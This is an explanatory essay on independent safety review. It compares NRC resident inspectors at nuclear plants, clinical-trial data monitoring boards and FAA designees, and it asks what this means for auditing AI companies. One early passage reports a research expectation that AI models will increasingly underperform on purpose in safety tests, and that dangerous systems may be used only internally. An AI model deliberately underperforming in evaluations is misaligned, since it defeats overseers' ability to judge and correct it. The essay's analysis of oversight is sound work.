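# Independent safety reviewers with inside knowledge: nuclear plants, clinical trials, aircraft makers and AI companies

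## Why reviewers need inside knowledge, and what independence requires

In an independent safety review, someone other than a product's maker checks the maker's safety work and ought to reach their own conclusions about whether the product is safe. The reviewer may be a government inspector, a panel of doctors, an engineer who acts for a regulator, or a research group with access to an AI company's systems. But the people who best understand a complex product usually work for its maker. An outsider can judge freely but may not know where to look, while an employee who knows where to look also has a salary, colleagues and a launch date to think about.

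According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AI companies' own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while assessors with no conflict of interest often don't have the access they would need to judge the risk. Older industries met this problem decades ago, and three American arrangements for dealing with it are still in use.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, has kept inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s and now has at least two at each. These resident inspectors each have one plant as their permanent workplace and watch the licensee, the company licensed to operate it.

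In a clinical trial, a data safety monitoring board (DSMB) of outside experts sees the results by treatment group while the trial is still running and advises whether to continue. The board sees these results before the sponsor, the company or institute that runs and pays for the trial.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises designees, private individuals who often work for the manufacturer, to make findings on its behalf. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA delegates approval powers to a company, which selects the employees who use them. Boeing held these powers when it developed the 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

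### What the files and the tests leave out

A maker's design knowledge is everything its people know about how the product works and fails, including what nobody wrote down. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that nobody has put into explicit form, and that perhaps nobody can. A reviewer can ask engineers about what they never wrote down, but has to work beside them or rely on their judgement for what they cannot write down.

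Even a simple safety test can require a lot of judgement. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, describes the bird-strike test, in which testers run a jet engine up to high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are expensive, so the FAA cannot destroy many of them, and each test has to reproduce the worst likely strike. Someone therefore has to decide where the engine is most vulnerable, because the bird must hit it there.

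In a bird strike on most modern airliner engines, the critical quantity is the stress on the leading edge of a fan blade. A heavier or faster bird changes the mass of the slice that each blade cuts from it, which can move the worst stress to another part, such as the blade's root. On some blades the main danger is a twist that knocks one blade into the next. Critics want the FAA to raise the required test speed from 200 knots, about the speed of take-off and landing, to 250 knots, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that 200 knots is the harsher test because it combines the heaviest slice of bird with the worst angle of impact, but the pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this.

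An FAA circular gives examples of what to consider when looking for the vulnerable point on an engine blade, but no formula for finding it on a particular blade. Someone who later reads the bird-strike test report learns that the engine survived, but much less about whether the testers aimed at the right spot. Downer reports a common view in aviation that complying with all the rules and passing all the required tests does not guarantee a safe aircraft.

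Downer concludes that the FAA would lack the familiarity to make such judgements even with unlimited money, and so has to judge the engineers instead of the engineering. The bird-strike case does not fully support that conclusion. The pilots who challenged the test speed did not build the engine either, yet they raised a serious objection based on their knowledge of how aircraft fly. Outsiders can find faults, but they are probably worst at finding those that depend on the details of one design.

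A test of a finished AI product misses some things for the more basic reason that much of what matters happens before the product is finished. A company produces a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. The company's own staff may then use the model, for instance to write software or do research. This internal use can last for months before release, and the public may know nothing about it.

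Brundage and colleagues point out that a company might use some dangerous systems only internally, which tests of public products would miss. They also expect models to become more likely to deliberately underperform in tests. Earlier access helps with part of this. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, tests pre-release snapshots that are as close as possible to the public version. In autumn 2026, outside evaluators went further and worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

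### Should the maker do the checking?

If knowledge is so hard to transfer, one answer is to let the companies that have it do some of the regulating. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Downer cites, observed that companies with high-risk technologies often help to regulate themselves, if only because nobody else knows enough. Similarly, *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) states the NRC's basic philosophy that the licensee is responsible for building and running the plant safely, and that an on-site inspector cannot take over that duty. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also gives outside assessors a limited role, which is to confirm the company's evaluations and claims where appropriate and to supplement its expertise.

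The maker may also have good reason to be careful. Downer gives the example of the DC-10, an airliner that had a string of well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. One airline took out full-page advertisements saying it owned none. Carriers cancelled their options to buy, few ordered its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Engineers also have a personal stake, since they and their families fly on the aircraft they build.

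But the DC-10 is weaker evidence than it looks. Downer calls the aircraft's bad record statistically questionable, so the market may have reacted to its reputation rather than to a defect. The market also reacted only after people had died. According to Perrow, safety pays in aviation because crashes harm people immediately and visibly, and the victims sometimes include influential people. Companies have much less to fear when their products cause harm that appears years later or falls on people who never bought them.

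Commercial pressure works in the other direction, and makers feel it before any accident happens. Downer notes that aircraft makers more or less stake the company on each new design, and finds it hard to believe that this does not affect their tolerance for risk. An engineer who helped to build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They add that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, and that developers cannot fully foresee what their systems will do in the outside world. That last point weakens the maker's strongest claim, that it knows best.

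There are good reasons for the maker to do the safety engineering, but they give little support for letting the maker decide whether that work is good enough. Someone who does not profit from the launch has to make that decision, even though most of the knowledge it requires comes from people who profit from the launch.

### How reviewers come to side with the company

A reviewer is captured when it serves the interests, or adopts the outlook, of the company it reviews instead of the public's. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the word more narrowly, for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly pushes regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Proving capture in this sense requires an account of the public interest that critics could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and evidence that the industry intended the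 shift and did enough to cause it. Few accusations of capture include all of this, and a regulator's decision that happens to please a company is not proof by itself.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency, and weak when the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere, so a reviewer with some sympathy for the company may still be worth having.

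Material interest is the familiar cause of regulatory capture. An agency may depend on the companies it oversees for its budget, or its staff may hope for better-paid jobs with them. Kwak (2014) reports in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

Kwak is more interested in influence that doesn't require money. People are more willing to accept a view from someone they see as one of their own, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. In one study he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by a team setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive from another office introduced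 himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who replied, "No, I'm one of you," was an official of the bank's own regulator, which kept staff on the premises.

The story is an anecdote, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that a shared outlook decided a regulator's policy. Still, Greher and colleagues quote a House committee that had a similar worry about nuclear plant inspectors, who would see more of the plant's staff than of their own colleagues. The committee thought some loss of objectivity would follow naturally, and said it meant no criticism of any inspector's character.

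A reviewer can also become dependent on the company for information, even without friendship or bribery. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who describes an agency that acts in good faith but lacks the means to examine sceptically what companies tell it. Kwak also cites another scholar, Wendy Wagner, who describes companies that overwhelm regulators with complicated material.

Placing reviewers on site can make them less dependent on an organization's records, but it can also lead them to share its outlook. After the first year and a half of resident inspection, Greher and colleagues reported that the NRC relied less on licensees' records because its inspectors could watch the work themselves. But the inspectors also spent every working day among the people they were watching.

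### Questions that an outsider can check

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) standards for auditing government bodies and programmes, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind when no outside influence compromises their judgement. They have independence in appearance when a reasonable and informed person would see no cause to doubt them. Because nobody can inspect a reviewer's mind, the questions below are ones that anyone with the contract and the organisation chart can ask. Most have a counterpart among GAO's examples of threats to independence.

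| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewer? | The reviewer reports to managers whose work is under review |
| Who selects the reviewer? | The company can shop around for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | One company provides much of the reviewer's income |
| Who can remove the reviewer? | The company can replace a reviewer over an unwelcome finding |
| Who sets the scope? | The company limits the time, the records or the choice of tests |
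| Who controls publication? | The company can alter the findings or hold them back |
| Who can stop the activity? | Only the company can, whatever the reviewer finds |

A good answer to one question may make up for a bad answer to another. The protections that GAO lists for government auditors include a rule that the legislature must be told if the head of an audit organisation is removed, and why. The rule leaves the power of removal in place but discourages its abuse. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the companies and their auditors. They write that developers currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use inside information, under contracts whose terms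 the public rarely sees.

The power to stop an activity is harder to reconcile with auditing principles. GAO treats making management decisions as a threat to an auditor's independence, because auditors who help run an organisation end up judging their own choices. The power to halt a reactor or a trial is narrower than a role in management, and it need not belong to the reviewer. But if nobody outside the company holds it, the effect of an unwelcome finding depends on the company's willingness to act.

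### Three tests of a review

A review arrangement can look sound on paper and still produce useless reviews, so the reviews themselves need checking too. The same three tests apply to nuclear inspectors, trial boards, aircraft designees and AI evaluators.

The strongest evidence that a reviewer understood the product is that it found faults the maker had missed or kept quiet about. What the reviewer saw and whom it could question also matter. Years of access are weak evidence if the reviewer read only what the company had prepared.

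The best evidence that a reviewer could reach an unwelcome conclusion is that a reviewer has done so and kept the job. A long run of approvals proves almost nothing, because it could result from either a safe product or a timid reviewer.

**Did that conclusion change anything?** A finding should lead to a different design, a later launch or a halt. Brundage and colleagues report one encouraging case: government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in AI models before release, and the developers dealt with them. The developers could fix those problems and still launch, though. A finding that required a company to give up a launch would be a much harder test.

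## Stationing government inspectors at nuclear plants

Before 1978, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. An operating reactor typically had about two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days. Greher and colleagues report that regional inspectors spent only about a quarter of their working time on inspection, and about four-fifths of their time at a plant reading documents. That left roughly 5% of their working time for watching people run or repair a reactor.

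In mid-1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial at two locations, where inspectors were based near a cluster of reactors instead of at a regional office. By the time the trial ended in late 1976, inspectors were spending more time on site and knew the plants better. The NRC saw no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity.

The agency then weighed four options: keeping inspectors near clusters of plants, as in the trial; giving each plant at least one full-time inspector; having inspectors at operating plants around the clock; or watching the control rooms 24 hours a day. It chose one full-time inspector per plant, which would more than double the time on site for about 30% more money than the existing programme. Round-the-clock inspection cost much more, and the NRC did not think it would make inspectors correspondingly more useful. The agency knew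 that its choice carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because it usually put a single inspector among the licensee's staff every day.

President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, the commissioners approved the plan in June, and the first residents moved to their plants in the summer of 1978. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of July, the commissioners had approved at least two residents for most sites. The new schedule called for 157 residents by the end of September 1980, instead of 98 by 1982.

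The NRC did not fully meet that goal. Every operating site had a resident inspector by 1981, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. But Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, notes that budget limits kept the agency from placing two at every site. Callan was then the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official.

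### What the job involves

Residents come from the Navy's nuclear programme, from the industry or straight from university. The NRC trains them, and a board of at least three members then tests how they would handle situations they are likely to meet at a plant. The current training rules, in NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), also include an assessment of the candidate's readiness for the site. When one resident replaces another, the two follow the handover process in NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025), so that the newcomer starts with some familiarity with the plant.

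In the 1990s the NRC had more inspector vacancies than trained candidates, so trainees often went to a plant within six months of joining the agency and finished qualifying while they worked there.

A resident inspector can go wherever an employee can. Residents walk alone, find their own documents and put questions directly to whoever can best answer them, whereas regional inspectors usually had a member of the licensee's staff walking with them and fetching documents. Residents can also arrive unannounced at night or on weekends. By mid-1979, the first residents were spending about 53% of their working time on inspection, twice the share of the regional inspectors. Better support might have raised that figure. The NRC sent residents' mail to the nearest post office, often 15 to 25 miles away, and some spent more than 15% of their time collecting it.

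On an ordinary day, a resident visits the control room, watches the operators work and reads their log. The resident also walks through parts of the plant, observes tests and repairs, and asks employees whether they have any safety concerns. Greher and colleagues describe residents who check that valves and switches are in the right positions after maintenance. A resident may also follow one safety test from the calibration of the instruments until the equipment returns to service, and then check the formulas used to calculate the result.

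Much of this work is part of the baseline inspection programme, which every operating plant receives regardless of performance. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) organises it around seven "cornerstones" of safety. Three concern the reactor itself: preventing events that start accidents, keeping the systems that limit accidents ready for use, and maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The others are emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security. Each procedure sets a minimum number of samples, such as plant areas to check for fire hazards, and inspectors choose them using estimates of accident risk.

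Suppose a resident inspector finds that someone has left a valve closed on a backup cooling pump. The inspector tells the operators, who have to correct the problem even if it is minor, and informs NRC managers if it is significant. NRC staff then decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is minor, the public inspection report will not normally list it as a finding. If it is more than minor, staff use a set of screening questions either to grade it green, meaning very low safety significance, or to send it for a detailed risk evaluation.

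For a fault in a reactor's safety systems, that evaluation usually estimates how much it raised the yearly probability of core damage. The finding is green if the increase is less than one in a million, white if it is between that and one in 100,000, yellow if it is up to one in 10,000, and red if it is higher. White, yellow and red findings generally bring extra inspections. The NRC decides how extensive these are by combining the findings with performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

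A resident has no personal power to shut down a reactor, so the resident's information has to reach the NRC officials who have that power. This keeps the resident out of running the plant, but even an excellent inspector depends on supervisors who may be hundreds of miles away.

No resident can be an expert in everything at a plant, so regional offices send specialists in subjects such as welding, radiation protection and security. A specialist who inspects the same subject at several plants can apply the same standard to each. The resident, who is at the plant every day, can tell the specialist where to look. Regional supervisors told interviewers in 1979 that they were using their inspectors more efficiently because residents had pointed out the licensees' weaknesses.

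### What residents learn, and what they don't

U.S. nuclear plants differ in design and in how companies run them. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, published in November 1983, found that resident inspectors generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new site. Some told GAO that, after a couple of years, they began to see patterns in faults they had noted separately, which led them to deeper problems. An inspector who visits for a week can find a badly maintained pump, but is less likely to know that the same crew left a similar pump in the same condition last spring.

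Inspectors get part of this knowledge from conversation. In interviews with 62 utility employees, many said they would tell an inspector more than the question required if the inspector was personable and concentrated on the big safety issues. This openness is useful, but it also gives inspectors a reason to stay on good terms with the people they inspect.

Resident inspectors learn a great deal about how a plant is run, repaired and modified, but much less about why the company that designed the reactor made its choices, what it calculated and what it left out. The company's engineers work elsewhere, and many finished their work on the plant decades ago.

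In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer saw the danger and wrote a memo in early 1978 urging the company to give its customers clearer instructions. The company had not sent those instructions by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, when operators made much the same mistake. A resident inspector at Three Mile Island could have watched the operators every day without learning about the memo.

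Engineering inspection, which regional teams carry out, is the part of the NRC's programme that comes closest to design knowledge. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, explains that these inspections are meant to stop a licensee's engineering work from introducing hidden design flaws into safety systems. King puts the main team inspection, held once every four years, at 490 hours, and the three narrower ones in the same period at 210 hours each. Even these inspections now concentrate on how well licensees maintain important equipment rather than on the original design.

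King's paper has some evidence that resident inspectors find significant problems. The NRC reviewed ten years of findings, 972 in all, about how well licensees identify and fix their own problems. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the large team inspection held at each plant every two years for this purpose. According to King, residents and regional inspectors are more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and when they follow up selected issues than during the team inspection. The comparison does not adjust for the many more hours inspectors spend on daily work, but it supports the original decision to rely on direct observation.

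### Keeping residents objective

Congress asked the NRC for a report on the programme partly because the House committee feared that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity. To guard against this, the NRC chose experienced people for the senior posts and did not send anyone to a plant whose operator had recently employed them. Supervisors telephoned the inspectors almost every working day. Inspectors could not share a car to work with plant employees or attend the operator's social events, and the restrictions extended to their families. In a small town where the plant was one of the main employers, these rules kept them out of much of the social life.

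The NRC thought a colleague at the same site might be the best protection, and other agencies with resident inspectors consistently recommended having one. But Greher and colleagues concede that the junior resident would not be a true peer, since many had never worked for the NRC before. A junior resident whose first boss at the agency is the senior resident may find it hard to say that the senior resident has grown too fond of the plant.

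The agency also limited how long a resident could stay. It has changed that limit repeatedly, as Callan's history and later NRC decisions show.

| When | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's advice against forced moves |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and wider experience |
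| From fiscal 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

GAO opposed forced moves mostly because of the expense to inspectors, the loss of staff and the time needed to learn a new plant. The NRC estimated that a resident would lose an average of $7,700 on each move because federal allowances did not cover the full expense. When the agency began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, it lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had been told they would move to a plant or had reason to expect it. New inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of training. A resident who moved every five years would also spend a significant part of each stay learning the plant.

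GAO found little sign that long stays made inspectors less objective. Clear evidence of this might have justified forced moves despite their drawbacks. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator had not identified any possible cases of lost objectivity. GAO reported one clear lapse by an NRC inspector, who accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee, but he was based at a regional office, not a plant.

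These reassurances are weaker than they sound. GAO acknowledged that the NRC had only limited ways to test objectivity, so inspectors could have lost objectivity without the NRC noticing. The number of violations an inspector reports is also hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the inspector has become too lenient or that the inspector has persuaded the licensee to fix problems early. In 1979 the NRC had a headquarters team that could check the work of regional and resident inspectors, but the team had not yet tried to assess their objectivity directly.

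GAO suggested cheaper protections. A resident could get a new supervisor every three years, more frequent visits from the regional office, or a two-week assignment at another plant. Most of the 21 residents whom GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary assignments. One said that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, which is hard after seeing only one plant.

The commissioners accepted GAO's advice in January 1984 and dropped the fixed limit. Supervisors already had written criteria for judging an inspector's objectivity, in an NRC manual chapter that GAO reprinted with its review. They were to look for patterns instead of isolated incidents. Worrying patterns might include repeatedly passing on the licensee's account without checking it, or becoming defensive when the NRC criticised the plant. Hostility to the licensee also counted as a loss of objectivity.

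The five-year limit returned in 1988. Callan thought it had helped residents stay objective, but presented no measurements. The change to seven years started as a budget measure, projected to save $1.75 million. By 2005 the NRC had made seven years the maximum for all residents (NRC, 2005). It lengthened the stays more because of money and staffing than because of any new evidence about objectivity.

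Callan's figures also suggest that the limit was not the main influence on how well residents knew their plants. In November 1997, the average junior resident had been at their site for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1, and 39 residents, about 22% of the total, had left the programme in the previous fiscal year. Many residents were therefore still in the one or two years that GAO's interviewees needed to learn a plant, and extending the limit would do little for those who left long before reaching it.

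The rules on conduct remain fairly strict. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with the plant's staff or contractors.

The nuclear industry pays for most of the NRC's work, through charges for particular services and annual fees. This differs from the dependence on one paying company that the auditing standards warn about. Congress sets the agency's budget and the fees are compulsory, so a licensee cannot stop paying because it dislikes a resident's report. The licensee also cannot choose or dismiss the resident. The industry would have to influence inspections through Congress, the White House or the commissioners.

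### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Two well-known failures happened at plants that had resident inspectors. The cases are useful because the residents were in similar positions, but the failures happened for quite different reasons.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Control room operators had periodically slept on duty for at least five months, especially on the night shift, and shift supervisors knew or should have known. The NRC learned of this from an allegation it received about a week before the order, not from its resident inspectors' observations.

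The residents did not know what happened in the control room at night. The programme's design made this gap likely. If two residents each work 40 hours a week and spend 53% of that time on inspection, they inspect for about 43 of the week's 168 hours, and they have a whole plant to cover. In 1977 the NRC considered watching control rooms 24 hours a day but decided against it. Continuous monitoring would probably have caught the sleeping operators or kept them awake. Occasional unannounced visits at night are much cheaper, but people who expect an inspector may be able to hide what they are doing.

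The NRC seems to have had the independence and authority it needed at Peach Bottom. It acted within days of getting the information, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. In 1988 the NRC fined the company $1.25 million and fined individual operators as well. The case suggests that employees need a safe, well-known way to report what they see to an on-site reviewer. Resident inspectors can provide one, since their job includes receiving safety allegations from plant employees.

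Davis-Besse is a more troubling case for stationing inspectors at plants. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the plant's reactor vessel found a hole in it about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and over several years the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was never meant to withstand the pressure, still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

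During the refuelling of April 2000, the licensee had photographed rust-coloured boric acid that had run down the reactor head, and included the photograph in an internal report that NRC staff could see. Rust had been clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid had been building up on air coolers. NRC inspectors knew about both problems. Nobody at the agency connected these facts and insisted that the licensee clean and examine the bare metal.

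So the resident inspectors had access but lacked the specialist knowledge to see what the clues meant, and the specialists did not supply it. Many people at the NRC and in the industry assumed that boric acid would dry out on a hot reactor head and do little harm. The licensee also misled the agency. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

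Independence is harder to judge. In the autumn of 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December for an inspection. The licensee wanted to run the plant until its planned refuelling at the end of March. The NRC did not issue the order, and the two sides agreed on 16 February as the shutdown date. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to reduce the financial cost to the licensee. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion and said that safety had come first.

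If the inspector general was right, the failure of independence happened at headquarters, among officials who did not live near the plant or see its employees every day, so rotating the resident inspectors more often would not have prevented it. Officials had the authority to shut the plant and chose not to use it. Still, an earlier shutdown would have prevented only a few weeks of corrosion that had taken years. The greater failure was in understanding, and it goes back at least to the photograph of April 2000.

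### Fewer hours and longer stays

In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit on a resident's stay from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. The same decision opened the job to people with general physical science backgrounds as well as engineers. It also made full-time remote work standard for up to three years after a resident finishes a tour, so that residents do not have to move immediately. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) had supported the ten-year limit because compulsory moves made it hard to recruit and keep inspectors. He does not discuss objectivity in these brief comments.

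By June 2026 the NRC (2026) had written the ten-year limit into its rules for residents at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on their objectivity. Staffing seems to have improved a little. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years. But an indicator that tracks residents' objectivity through the variety of their experience was red, the worst rating. Aird attributes this to the government shutdown late that year and expects the rating to recover.

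The larger change is a 38% cut to the baseline inspection programme, which the commissioners approved in March 2026. It reduces inspections at a typical site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Some of the pressure for the cut came from Congress, which passed a law in 2024 requiring the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. More came from President Trump, who signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, directing the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators.

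| Part of the programme | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49% |

King argues that plants have become safer and need less inspection. Since 2000 the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident has fallen by about 60%. Emergency reactor shutdowns have fallen by about half since the programme's first five years, and findings above green have become about 70% less common since 2015. These improvements are substantial, but they happened while the NRC was inspecting plants for about 2,000 hours a year, so they can't show how plants will perform with 1,200. King acknowledges that with less inspection, inspectors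 might miss hidden faults or recognise the early signs of decline later.

Each plant keeps at least two residents, and the NRC (2026) presents them as central to the new system. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also stresses in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that the two residents stay and that the NRC can add hours if a plant performs badly. But the residents will lose 232 hours a year of their usual inspections and take on some work that regional specialists used to do, including at least 40 hours on an engineering inspection. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' instruction to train residents for these tasks.

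The commissioners also cut engineering inspection further than King had asked. King proposed replacing the existing inspections, which average 280 hours a year, with a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners decided to hold it once every three years, or about 58 hours a year. They were more cautious about the team that checks how licensees fix their own problems. King wanted to give its work to resident inspectors, but the commissioners kept the team, made it smaller and cut its visits from every two years to every three.

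This shifts the programme away from its weakest point at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had people on site but too little specialist understanding of what they saw. King recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem found at Davis-Besse, citing industry performance and a survey. The NRC has learned much more about this corrosion since 2002, and the wider inspection of pipes and welds continues. Even so, a long period without trouble is weak evidence that a check is unnecessary, because the check may have helped prevent trouble.

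The new way of grading findings raises a similar concern, because outsiders will see fewer early warnings. In most cases a problem will now count as more than minor only if it has had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job. Problems that might make equipment less reliable in future will usually count as minor, as a dirty reactor head that still held pressure might well have. Licensees still have to fix minor problems, but fewer will appear in public reports. King expects the change to make grading more consistent across NRC regions, which used to report very different numbers of green findings.

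King mentions a formal dissent about the new grading criteria, which the NRC has not published. The paper's sign-off sheet shows that the head of Region III, the NRC office responsible for Davis-Besse and other Midwestern plants, did not concur.

Since 1991 the NRC has staged mock attacks on nuclear plants to see whether their guards can stop them. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency will stop leading these drills by 2028. Licensees will lead them while the NRC watches, a change that bears on who designs the test.

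### Who the commissioners answer to

The resident programme protects inspectors from the licensee but offers little protection against pressure from above the NRC. Congress set up the agency as an independent commission of five members who serve fixed terms. Presidents could appoint commissioners but in practice did not dismiss them over policy.

That changed in 2025. In February, an executive order required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. In May, Executive Order 14300 set deadlines for rewriting the NRC's rules and aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. President Trump dismissed Hanson from the commission on 13 June, the day after Hanson signed his vote on the ten-year limit. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

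The officials who decide what to do with a serious finding now have more reason to worry about how the White House will react, although licensees still don't control their resident inspectors and NRC staff can still report what they find. A president who wants many more reactors quickly may share some interests with the companies that build and run them. The most disputed decision at Davis-Besse was made at NRC headquarters, so pressure there could weaken oversight even if every resident inspector did the job perfectly.

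In a letter to the NRC's chairman on 18 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately assessed the combined effect of all its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The letter covers 27 sets of new rules as well as the inspection changes. The committee asked the NRC to explain who took part in developing and approving the rules, and to provide the formal dissents that NRC staff have filed. The NRC plans to finish its own review of the new inspection programme by December 2028.

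## Giving a clinical trial's unfinished results to an outside board

The inside knowledge of a data safety monitoring board is the trial's results by treatment group, which the sponsor has agreed not to see while the trial is running. Board members may meet only twice a year and don't have to visit the sponsor's laboratories, whereas a resident inspector learns about a nuclear plant by spending every working day there.

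### Why the sponsor shouldn't look

Researchers usually test a drug by randomly assigning some patients to take it and others to take an older treatment or a placebo, which looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. A large trial can last for years, and if the drug is harming people, someone has to find out before it ends.

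The doctors treating patients in a trial often can't tell whether the drug is causing harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. Its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a trial in people with diabetes. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people even without the drug, so one patient's heart attack is little evidence against it. The harm can be seen only by comparing the number of heart attacks among patients who got the drug with the number among those who didn't.

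A sponsor could do this counting itself, but would then struggle to run the rest of the trial fairly. Sponsors often have good reasons to change a trial midway, such as slow enrolment or news from another study. Suppose a sponsor wants to stop enrolling patients over 75 and knows that the drug is doing badly in that group. The change would make the drug look better, and even an honest sponsor couldn't prove that this knowledge played no part in the decision. The FDA warns that nobody could measure or correct the resulting bias. Showing the results to only one trusted employee may not help, because colleagues could guess them from that person's expression.

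A sponsor has its own reasons to want an outside board. As long as it hasn't seen the results, it can change the trial without arousing suspicion. It also avoids some legal problems over its shares, because its managers don't know whether the drug is working.

### From a 1967 report to today's guidance

The Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling patients in 1965, compared five drugs with a placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. It had 53 clinical sites, and the National Heart Institute, the government body that paid for it, was unsure how to oversee a trial that large. In 1967, a committee led by Bernard Greenberg recommended that senior scientists who contributed no data to a trial should oversee it, and that there should be a way to end the trial early on the advice of outside consultants. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006)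 quotes the main recommendations of this Greenberg Report.

Until 1968, the project's investigators could see the results as they accumulated. In April of that year, the project's policy board recommended that they stop seeing them and that a new safety committee review them instead. This committee was not very independent. Its original members were institute staff, staff of the centre that handled the data, two people with senior roles in the trial, and one outside statistician. But the policy board above it was made up of outsiders, and other outside experts joined the committee later.

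Government-funded trials were the first to give unfinished results to an outside board. The practice became common in drug companies' own trials in the 1990s, as more of those trials measured deaths and other serious outcomes. The FDA published guidance on these boards in 2006 and proposed a replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in 2024. The draft responds to changes in practice, including longer charters, boards for smaller trials and boards that oversee all the trials of one drug. According to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an undated article from Advarra, a company that sells services to trial sponsors, the draft has not taken effect, so the 2006 version remains the FDA's final guidance.

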